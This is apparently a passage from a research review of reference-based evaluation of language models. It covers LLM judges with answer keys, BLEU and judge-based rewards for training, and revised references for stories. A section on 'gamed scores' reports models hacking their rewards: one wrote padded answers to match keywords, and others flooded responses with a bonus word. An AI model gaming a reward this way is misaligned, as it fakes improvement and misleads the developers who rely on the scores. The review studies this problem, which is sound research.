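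References helped weaker judges most. Judges with up to 9 billion parameters went from 70.5% to 77.1% on average, and the two largest from 82.3% to 84.0%. Even mediocre references helped a small judge somewhat. On the four datasets other than HREF, Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.0% without references, 73.1% with references by Tülu 2 7B (an older model of the same size), and 73.5% with GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 0.2 points from the Tülu references, but 2.4 from GPT-4o's. Unlike BLEU, a judge can use its own knowledge when the reference is poor.

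More references added little here too. When each judge voted several times, with a different model's reference each time, the average on those four datasets rose from 78.2% to 78.9%. Putting three references into one prompt gave at most 76.2%, so these judges did better with one reference at a time.

### Using BLEU as a training reward

To train models with BLEU, Chang and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt (eight in this case) and each response gets a reward. The training algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

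advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four responses have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.24, their advantages are about −0.9, −0.6, −0.2 and +1.7. If a differently worded reference halves all four scores, the advantages stay the same. Low BLEU scores for good chat answers are therefore harmless in themselves, as long as better responses score higher than worse ones.

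The researchers call their method BLEUBERI. They selected 50,000 prompts with references from the data for Tülu 3; humans wrote 45% of the references. They trained on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts gave a final benchmark average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest, which is slightly worse than no training.

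The table shows averages over four sets of chat prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. "Imitation" is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the references word by word. The Llama model was given some of this training before the experiment because it could barely hold a conversation without it.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
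| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU came within 2.4 points of training with the reward model on the two Qwen models and slightly ahead of it on Llama. BLEU also computes a score up to 48 times faster and needs no preference data. But imitation with the same number of training steps did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. The references are clearly useful for training, but these results give little reason to use BLEU instead of imitating them directly. The strongest argument for BLEU is factual accuracy. On all three question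 sets tested, web searches supported a larger share of the BLEU-trained model's claims than of either alternative's. On one set, the model trained with the reward model did equally well on a score that also counts how many supported claims an answer makes. However, the imitation model in the factual accuracy test appears to be the one with less training.

Two co-authors who had not helped to set up the task compared 120 pairs of responses from the 7B models trained with BLEU and with the reward model, without knowing which model wrote which response. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favor, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. The second rater preferred the other model's response in the remaining 47.5% of cases, and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's.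 In the 63 cases where both raters had a clear preference, their kappa was only 0.34. The evaluation makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but it is too small to show that the models are equal.

Agreement with people was a poor guide to what works in training. The combination of BLEU and a reward model had agreed with users best, but as a reward it gave 43.9, below BLEU alone (45.3) with the same references. References by Llama 3.1 8B (41.9) trained the model about as well as Claude's (42.4) and slightly better than DeepSeek-V3's (41.2). Gemini's gave 34.6, almost no improvement over the untrained model. They averaged 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 during training, so it often could not match their length. Five writers are too few to say much about the relationship, and differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

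### How BLEU did in other groups' experiments

Other researchers have found BLEU less effective as a reward. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, used 10,000 prompts with references by GPT-4o mini. On five sets of open-ended prompts, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 31.6 after training with BLEU, 36.3 after imitation and 37.3 with a newer reward model. However, they chose their prompts at random, which had lowered the score from training with BLEU by 4.6 points in the earlier test, so the choice of prompts could explain much of the gap between BLEU and the reward model.

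*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared the released BLEUBERI models with models trained from the same starting points with a reward model. On chat and creative writing, the BLEUBERI models averaged 11.6 for Llama and 19.7 for Qwen, while the reward-model versions averaged 24.0 and 30.2. The reward-model versions also wrote out their reasoning before answering and used different training prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence about the reward. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), models trained with word-matching metrics did substantially worse than models trained with a reward model or with PrefBERT, a small learned metric. LLM judges produced most of these scores.

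### Using a judge with a reference for training

Shi and colleagues combined imitation with comparison. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts, at a cost of about $40, and two smaller models first learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five new responses to every prompt, compared all ten possible pairs itself using the RefEval prompt and the reference, and kept the best and worst response. The last step was DPO, a training method that minimizes

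loss = −log σ(β log(p(b)/p₀(b)) − β log(p(w)/p₀(w)))

where b and w are the best and worst response, p is the probability that the model gives to a response, p₀ is the same probability before this step, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model is held to its starting point. The loss falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

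The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares each answer with one by GPT-4. The models below "Imitation only" all start from the imitation model and differ in how the best and worst responses were chosen.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
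| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Own judgment, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Own judgment, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Similarity to the reference improved on imitation, but a judge improved on imitation much more, even without the reference. Giving the judge the reference added another 2.3 to 5.6 points, which brought it level with the reward model or slightly ahead. The reference clearly helped both models on coding and mathematics, where BLEU had been weakest. On creative tasks, it helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. The failure on mathematics therefore seems to come from matching words, not from using a model's answer as the reference.

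### Narrower answers and gamed scores

Rewarding a model for resembling one reference could make its answers more uniform. A model trained only to maximize this reward would do best by always giving the answer with the highest expected score. The same is true when the reward comes from a reward model, but a reward model can give high scores to several very different answers, which isn't possible when answers are scored by their similarity to one reference. Developers usually limit the effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the original model.

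The model also writes without access to the reference. Over thousands of prompts, it can learn the references' common features, such as format and level of detail, more easily than the wording of any one reference. Jiang and colleagues found this kind of difference between training by imitation and training on their reward, which checks for keywords from the reference. The model trained by imitation matched the references' wording better on prompts it had trained on, but lost that advantage on new prompts.

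On WildBench's creative tasks, Chang and colleagues found no sign of harm. The 7B Qwen model scored 66.7 with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 with one pass of imitation. BLEU scored 3.1 points below the reward model on the 3B model and 3.1 points above it on Llama. But these scores rate one response per prompt, so a model that told nearly the same story every time could do well. Jiang and colleagues measured variety by drawing five responses to each prompt and computing their BLEU scores against each other, where lower means more varied. Their keyword reward gave 24.0, compared with 23.9 for a reward model and 23.7 for the developer's chat version. This is good evidence for their reward but weaker evidence for BLEU, because their reward leaves most of the wording free, while BLEU rewards matching phrases.

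Gaming is a different problem, in which the model raises its score without improving its answers. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues tested a simplified keyword reward that counted only the share of the reference's keywords that appeared in a response. The model wrote extremely long answers to include more of them, and its benchmark average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The full version divides the longest matching sequence of keywords by the larger of the two keyword counts, so repeating keywords or putting them in the wrong order doesn't raise the score.

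BLEU's precision, clipping and brevity penalty give similar protection against padding, repetition and very short answers. Chang and colleagues still noticed that the 3B model trained with BLEU began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", even though fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so it can't have earned much reward. Qwen models trained with the reward model often began theirs with "Sure!", which suggests that GRPO amplified a tendency these models already had.

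Reward models can be gamed too. To test this, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* added a bonus to a reward model's score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Within 100 training steps, the share of responses with that word rose from 3% to 95%. A fixed reference gives a model fewer ways to game the score, but it doesn't eliminate them. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a speech model on several word-matching metrics in turn. Each metric improved most when it was the reward, usually at the expense of the others, though BLEU gave the best average. BLEUBERI trained for only one pass through 5,000 prompts, so it doesn't show what a model would learn to exploit over a much longer run.

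### Shared tastes and the lack of a stronger writer

When language models write the reference, judge the responses and score the benchmark, they may share preferences that people don't have. This could affect Shi and colleagues' training results, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored them, but it is unlikely to affect their accuracy figures much, because people decided which response was better.

When GPT-4o mini wrote the references instead of DeepSeek-V3, the trained Llama model's score on AlpacaEval fell from 73.1 to 44.4, but its score on Arena-Hard barely changed (58.7 to 58.3). Arena-Hard has more coding and mathematics, where answers are more often either right or wrong. AlpacaEval has more open-ended requests, and part of what the model learned from DeepSeek-V3 may have been a style that the benchmark's judge prefers. The model may also have learned to write better answers, and only human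 ratings could show how much each contributed.

Adding judges is not a reliable remedy. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that if a judge is biased against correct answers of a certain kind, a model trained on its verdicts learns to refuse such questions even when it could answer them correctly. Using several judges did not fix this, because they shared the bias. References written by several models could have the same weakness if those models share an error.

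The method also depends on having a stronger model to write the references. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, well above the models that learned from it. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use, and GPT-4o gained little from references it had written itself.

People can still correct such references. An expert revised 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial dataset without seeing the responses being compared. With RefEval, the revisions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 86.8% to 88.4%, and that of GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, from 86.7% to 88.6%. The expert worked only on prompts where GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so any changed verdict could only raise GPT-4o's accuracy. GPT-4.1's similar gain is better evidence that the revisions helped, although the two models probably make many of the same mistakes.

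## Finance and mathematics questions: correct, wrong and missing answer keys

A question in accounting or geometry usually has one good answer, while a chat request has many. Suppose a company leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, and pays $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to December 31 is $7,875. An answer of $3,000, the amount paid in that period, is wrong even if it is clearly explained. Quality on such questions is mostly correctness, so one reference should be enough if it is right.

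In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much depends on that condition. The telephone question comes from BFF-Bench, a set of 160 finance questions they built with analysts at a financial services company. The analysts wrote the questions and answers from scratch and checked them, which took about an hour per question.

### Faulty keys in a standard benchmark

The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose answer keys came from GPT-4. They checked the keys and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

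One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula is

area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

and the correct calculation is ½ |0 − 3 − 3| = 3. GPT-4's key has the right formula but turns the first −3 into +3. The terms then cancel, the area comes out as 0, and the key concludes that the three points lie on a straight line. A judge that follows this key marks the correct answer wrong. Krumdick and colleagues rewrote the faulty keys before using them.

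Answer keys written by experts can also contain small mistakes. In one finance question, some securities are worth $550,750,000, but the expert's answer uses $550,744,249. Both figures give the same result, 34.53%.

Six language models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response and counted it as wrong if it contained a single error. Even with an answer key, all three reached the same definite verdict on only 54% of responses. The researchers dropped the 14% without a clear majority, so the results below exclude the answers that people found hardest to mark.

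### How much a right key helps

Five of the models then judged the responses using different kinds of answer key. The table shows their agreement with the human verdicts on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Key in the judge's prompt | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which people had verified | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
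| Expert's answer, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so the gap between the top two rows could be due to chance. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a key's correctness matters more than who wrote it, and that checking a model's answer is enough. Checking saves work only when the model's answer is correct. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, so a person would have to write or correct the keys for the rest.

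The wrong key did far more harm than an irrelevant one, which judges seem to have ignored. A judge that followed a wrong key perfectly would reject nearly every response and have a kappa of about zero. The actual kappa was 0.21, so judges sometimes accepted correct responses anyway. In most of these cases they made a reasoning error, such as claiming that the response and the key agreed when they did not.

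The figure for expert keys may be slightly too high, because the people who marked the responses were told to treat the same keys as correct, so any errors in the keys would have misled both them and the judge. The verified GPT-4o answers are better evidence, since they raised kappa by 0.15 even though the markers did not use them as a key.

A correct key helps little when a measure only compares wording. A second test used each measure to pick the correct response from a pair, one correct and one incorrect, to the same question. BLEU reached a kappa of 0.15 with the expert's answer as the key, and it was also weak on mathematics in chat requests. The best embedding model reached 0.35, and the best reward model, which used no key, reached 0.44. Every LLM judge with an expert key scored higher than all of these.

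An answer key can also matter more than the strength of the judge. When marking single responses, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.63 with expert keys, while GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 0.47 without them. The advantage nearly disappeared when the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response, with F1 scores of 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

Answer keys work best when the answer is a short fact. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) found that one judge with a key reached a kappa of 0.93 with human verdicts on trivia questions. Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and needs longer answers. People also found those answers harder to mark. All three annotators agreed on 82% to 86% of them, compared with 93% to 99% for trivia.

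### A judge's own answer as the key

A developer without a key can have the judge answer each question first and then use that answer as the key. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on the pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The table shows kappa separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No key | Own answer as key | Expert key |
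|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as the key, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly. Using the expert key instead raised the kappa on the incorrectly answered questions to 0.83. The drop from 0.30 to 0.16 is less certain, given margins of error of 0.08 to 0.09, but using its own wrong answer as the key clearly did not help GPT-4o.

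An average over all questions hides this problem. GPT-4o's overall F1 score rose from 0.82 without a key to 0.86 with its own answers as the key, because it had answered most questions correctly. Without a correct key, a developer can't tell which questions it got wrong.

Judges were also more likely to accept their own wrong responses than other models' wrong ones. The difference was especially large when they had no key or used their own answer. Expert keys reduced this difference and both kinds of marking error.

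### Keys that contradict what the judge has learned

A correct key helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this with 13 judges and about 3,450 questions from four collections. It replaced each correct key with a false one in two ways. Random replacements came from other questions with the same type of answer, such as 126 instead of 10 for the number of University of California campuses. GPT-5 wrote the plausible replacements, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland.

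Each question also had two candidate answers, one sentence stating the true answer and one stating the false answer. The judge had to mark them by the key. With the false key, it should accept the false sentence and reject the true one, so a judge that follows instructions can score 100% with either key.

The table shows results for random replacements on SciQ, a collection of science questions.

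| Judge | Accuracy, correct key | Accuracy, false key | Accepted the false answer, which matched the false key | Accepted the true answer despite the false key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |

The last two columns show that the judges failed in different ways. With a false key, GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as if an answer had to match both the key and what the model had learned. Qwen3 4B accepted most answers that matched either one. In one example, the false key named Bing Russell as the main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge reasoned that the key was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the answer that matched the key.

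This tendency can lead a judge to accept a correct answer when the key is wrong. A judge that can work out the triangle's area might accept 3 even though the key lists 0. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o list the errors in a key that mixed up annuities and individual retirement accounts, and accept the correct response.

But this protection is unreliable. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14.5% of the true answers when given random false keys, and 6.3% when given plausible false keys, which are closer to real errors. A judge also has to know the answer to overrule a key sensibly, and if it does, it has less need of a key.

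The same tendency could make a judge misapply a correct key when it has learned something false or out of date, but the evidence for this is weaker. For questions where a judge's own answer differed from the correct key, the researchers compared its accuracy when given the correct key with its accuracy when given its own answer as the key. On NQ-Open, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the two were nearly equal, so judges followed correct keys about as well as keys that repeated their own mistakes, perhaps because many of those mistakes were guesses. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.83 with expert keys on finance and mathematics questions it had got wrong suggests that a judge can follow a key that contradicts its own answer. Accuracy also dropped only slightly for facts that change quickly, which a model is most likely to have learned in an outdated form.

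False keys that named famous people caused larger drops than those that named obscure people, which suggests that judges depart from the key most when they have strong associations with the names involved. The greatest risk to a correct key is therefore probably a common false belief that contradicts it.

Prompting helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the key cut its loss of accuracy on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points, though it reduced the loss with plausible replacements. GPT-5, a newer model, never lost more than 2.8 points on any collection. A judge like this benefits almost fully from a correct key but also marks by a wrong one, so checking the keys becomes more important as judges improve.

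### Marking answers without a key

Without an answer key, many LLM judges accept too many wrong answers. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in three languages. Adding the key reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some of their tests, and the changes generally matched human annotations.

One reason may be that most answers look good to a judge that sees them alone. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single chat responses without a reference. Their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from mediocre ones.

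Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested whether a much stronger judge still needs a key. Their 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells. Some require one number from one paper, while others require a median or a trend across many papers. A program computed the keys from 45,441 records of individual devices. Six systems that used the same language model but found information in different ways answered every question. Of their answers, 20.4% were correct.

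| Judge | Key? | Cohen's kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | No | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Here too, small judges with an answer key agreed with the truth more than a far stronger judge without one. Leniency was mainly a problem with the small judges. Without a key, Qwen3 8B marked 62.1% of the answers correct, three times the true figure. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 23.0% correct, which is close to the true figure only because its errors nearly canceled out. It rejected almost a third of the correct answers and accepted a smaller share of the wrong ones, but there were four times as many wrong answers.

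The judge received both the key and the rule for how far an answer could differ from it, so its task was mostly to compare two numbers. This makes its near-perfect result less impressive. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about their own test on questions with one correct answer, where correct answers repeated the reference and were therefore easy to recognize. Balanced accuracy in that test was 0.919 when the judge had the reference answer and 0.645 when it had neither that answer nor the relevant knowledge.

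Giving the judge evidence instead of a key has mixed results. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, the relevant knowledge alone raised balanced accuracy to 0.852. For the solar cell questions, passages from the literature and records of database searches raised Claude's kappa only from 0.557 to 0.576. Eight passages can't confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. Even for questions about a single paper, Claude accepted 30.0% of the wrong answers when it had the passages. These papers report many devices, so a judge can easily mistake an ordinary cell's efficiency for the best cell's.

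Computed keys need checking too. Han and colleagues found 13 device records with implausibly high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor or dim light. Six of the 755 keys depended on these records, and leaving out those six questions changed kappa by at most 0.005.

### Ranking models without a key

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that judges without answer keys can rank models by accuracy surprisingly well, although the results above make such judges look unusable for factual questions. They used five benchmarks that have answer keys, including school mathematics and graduate-level science, and removed any multiple-choice options. They gave a small judge, gpt-oss-20b, two models' answers to the same question without the key, and it picked the answer it considered more likely to be correct.

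The researchers converted these choices into a strength θ for each model with the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Two models of equal strength each win half of their comparisons, and a model that leads by 1 wins 73%. The strengths are the values that best fit all the observed wins and losses.

On four of the benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of the pairs of models were ordered differently than in the ranking by accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the figure was 20%. The figure was 38.2% when the same judge marked single SimpleQA answers as correct or incorrect. Remeli and Hardt report that the two methods gave similar results with a strong judge.

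Like flawed translation references, wrong verdicts can leave a ranking intact. Suppose a judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. A model with true accuracy a then has

reported accuracy = f + (t − f) × a

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 50% of wrong ones (f = 0.5), a model that is right 40% of the time scores 66%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are far too high, but their order is correct. The order stays correct as long as t is greater than f and both rates are the same for every model.

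The rates differed in the solar cell test, where Qwen3 14B without a key accepted 45.7% of wrong answers overall but 67.9% of those from the system that answered from memory. It therefore put that system's accuracy at 65% or higher, when the true figure was 4.2%, and ranked it first although it was the worst of the six. Kendall's tau between this ranking and the true one was 0.07.

Claude Opus 5.5 also accepted wrong answers at uneven rates, with 46.6% accepted from the system that could query the device database and 6% to 11% from systems that searched the text of papers. This raised the database system's reported accuracy from 52.6% to 66.4%. That system was already the best, so the error exaggerated its lead without changing its rank. Claude's tau was 0.73.

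Comparing answers in pairs removes part of the problem. A judge that would accept both answers on their own has to choose one, so leniency can't raise both scores. Judges still make mistakes, but Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that they are inconsistent mostly on texts or systems of similar quality, where an error barely affects the overall ranking.

However, comparing answers in pairs doesn't prevent a judge from favoring a system whose wrong answers are unusually convincing. In about 60% of the comparisons in Remeli and Hardt's tests, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner. The more accurate model still tended to win. A ranking from these pairs alone had a tau of 0.68 with the accuracy ranking, compared with 0.8 for all pairs. The judge must have responded to other features of the answers that tend to accompany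 accuracy.

One such feature was whether an answer repeated itself after giving the final result. When Remeli and Hardt varied this feature, one answer's chance of winning fell from 0.81 to 0.29. The effect disappeared on pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. Correcting for length, formatting and a judge's preference for its own model family hardly changed the rankings.

This kind of signal may not carry over to the solar cell systems. Remeli and Hardt compared different models, and a more capable model probably knows more and writes better answers. The six solar cell systems all used the same model, so their style is a weaker sign of their accuracy. Han and colleagues based their rankings on verdicts on single answers. Judging the answers in pairs would show whether comparison is enough to move the worst system out of first place.

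A ranking made without answer keys is therefore most useful for choosing among different models. It does not show how often the chosen model is right, which a bank or laboratory would want to know before relying on it, and it cannot reliably show whether any single answer is correct.

Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with answer keys before using it without them. The sample would let a developer estimate t and f and recover the true accuracy as (reported accuracy − f) / (t − f). But the rates must come from the system under test. With Qwen3 14B's average rates (t = 0.589 and f = 0.457), the formula would put the accuracy of the system that looked nothing up at more than 140%.

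## Stories: references rewritten for each response

A fixed reference text should do the most harm in story writing, because a story can continue in many good ways, whereas the answer to a finance question can be written down in advance. Earlier evidence was mixed. In HREF, the human answer made the larger Llama judge worse on brainstorming, while Chang and colleagues saw no harm on creative tasks after training models with BLEU. *REVISEVAL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same judges on stories and on three tasks that give the writer less freedom.

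The researchers used outputs that people had already rated: translations from Chinese to English, sentences written from lists of facts, news summaries, and continuations that five models from 2021 or earlier wrote for 200 story openings. The two judges were the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and a Llama 3.1 8B model that the researchers had trained on GPT-4's evaluations.

The table gives Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, between each method's scores and the human ratings. The rows labeled "revision" use a new kind of reference, explained below.

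| Method | Translation | Facts to sentences | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, human reference | 14.5 | 23.1 | 10.7 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4, no reference | 34.6 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4, human reference | 41.5 | 37.4 | 32.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4, revision | 40.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama, no reference | 30.8 | 38.8 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama, human reference | 35.8 | 39.2 | 34.1 | 8.8 |
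| Llama, revision | 33.1 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 26.0 |

Giving GPT-4 a human reference raised its scores' correlation with human judgments from 34.6 to 41.5 on translation but lowered it from 23.8 to 17.6 on stories. Neither effect shows in the average over the four tasks, which hardly changed (32.1 to 32.2). On stories, Llama's correlation fell by 17 points, and BLEU's was about zero, so similarity to the human story did not indicate quality.

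### Turning a response into its own reference

The researchers' remedy, RevisEval, makes a new reference for every response it scores:

1. A language model (the reviser) receives the request, the response and a criterion such as fluency. Its instructions are to improve the response on that criterion, or to return it unchanged if it is already good enough.
2. The revised text becomes the reference. The researchers call it a response-adapted reference.
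3. A judge compares the original response with this reference and gives a score from 1 to 5. BLEU or another similarity measure can take the judge's place.

One story opens with a two-year-old cousin eating an apple. In the model's continuation, the cousin brought apples from class, dropped them, "began to throw them back up" and had a hard time. In the human continuation, the cousin choked at a party, and people hit him on the back until he spat the apple out. The reviser kept the model's plot but fixed the wording. In the revision, the cousin dropped the apples by accident, tossed them around while trying to pick them up, and struggled to manage them.

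People rated the model's continuation 3.8. GPT-4 rated it 1 with no reference, 1 with the human story as the reference, and 3 with the revision. This example therefore shows a benefit from the revision but no harm from the human story.

In the example, the revised story is a clearer account of a boy dropping apples, but it lacks the danger and rescue of the human story. Comparing a response with its own revision can show how well the response tells its story, but it gives little evidence about whether a different story would have been better. The method therefore suits a criterion like fluency more than one like originality.

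### How much the revision adds

On stories, the revision beat the human reference by 7.5 points with GPT-4 and 17.2 with Llama, but it beat using no reference by only 1.3 and 0.2 points. If the 1,000 continuations were independent, each correlation would have a standard error of about 2 points, so these smaller gains could easily be chance. Llama's Pearson correlation, which the paper also reports, was lower with the revision (29.0) than with no reference (35.0). The revision therefore mostly avoids the damage that a human reference causes on stories, and a tester could avoid it more easily by leaving the reference out.

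The largest gains over using no reference came on tasks where an ordinary reference also works. GPT-4 gained 6.1 points on translation and Llama gained 4.6 on summaries, but the human reference did slightly better than the revision on both tasks.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely a reference resembles the response. In translation, the human reference and the revision were about equally similar to the system output (65 and 63 on a scale based on BERTScore), so revising could add little. For stories, the human reference scored 13 and the revision 28. Across the six datasets they compared, references tended to help more where similarity was higher. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that similarity is the cause.

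Revisions made a bigger difference to measures that only match words. On stories, using a revision as the reference raised ROUGE's Spearman correlation with human judgments from 2.3 to 17.2 (times 100). With ten paraphrases of the human reference, as in the method of Tang and colleagues, the correlation was only 1.5, probably because paraphrases add no new plots. But ROUGE with a revision had only about half the correlation of GPT-4 judging without a reference (33.3).

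### Revised references for chat requests

The researchers also tested RevisEval on pairs of chat responses where people had chosen the better one. These datasets have no human references, so they compared its rewritten references with a model's direct answer to the request. One of these datasets, LLMBar, tests whether judges notice when an attractive response has not followed the instructions.

| Judge | Reference | MT-Bench (1,284 pairs) | AlpacaFarm (501 pairs) | LLMBar (419 pairs) |
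|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's revision | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| Llama | None | 67.4% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| Llama | Llama's answer | 74.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama | Llama's revision | 75.2% | 64.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama | GPT-4's answer | 78.0% | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama | GPT-4's revision | 79.3% | 67.1% | 64.9% |

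With GPT-4 as the judge, using the revision as the reference worked best on MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, while using a direct answer did better on LLMBar by only about four pairs. The researchers suggest that each LLMBar instruction has one ideal response, so a model can write a suitable reference without seeing the responses.

On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 was a worse judge when the reference was its own direct answer to the request. One request was to classify the words "happy" and "joyful", and the two responses were "Happy -> Emotions" and "Emotions". GPT-4's answer was that the words are synonyms, and with this as the reference, it faulted both responses for not saying so. With the reviser's reference, "Emotions", it picked the second response, as people had.

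For the Llama judge, the choice of writer mattered more than the choice between answering and revising. Averaged over the three datasets, replacing Llama with GPT-4 as the writer added about four points. Revising a response instead of answering the request added one or two.

Using more references raised the judge's agreement on MT-Bench slightly, from 83.0% to 84.1%. GPT-4 revised a response five times, each time for one criterion such as accuracy or creativity, and the judge took a majority vote over the five resulting references.

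### What distance from a revision measures

RevisEval compares each response with a revised version of itself instead of a fixed reference shared by all responses, so the score depends partly on how much the reviser chose to change. Suppose two stories each have 100 words. The reviser changes 10 words of a dull but tidy story and 40 words of an ambitious one with clumsy sentences. A measure that counts unchanged words gives the dull story 90% and the ambitious one 60%, regardless of which one readers prefer. The instructions don't ask for the smallest possible changes, so the amount of rewriting can reflect the reviser's taste as well as the response's faults. This should be less of a problem with an LLM judge, which can consider what the changes were.

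The story test probably favored RevisEval, because continuations by models from 2021 contain plain errors that a reviser can fix. If a response's writer is better than the reviser, the revision might be worse than the response, and any similarity measure would then lower the response's score for differing from it. RevisEval would have the same weakness as a human reference translation that ranks below the best systems' output.

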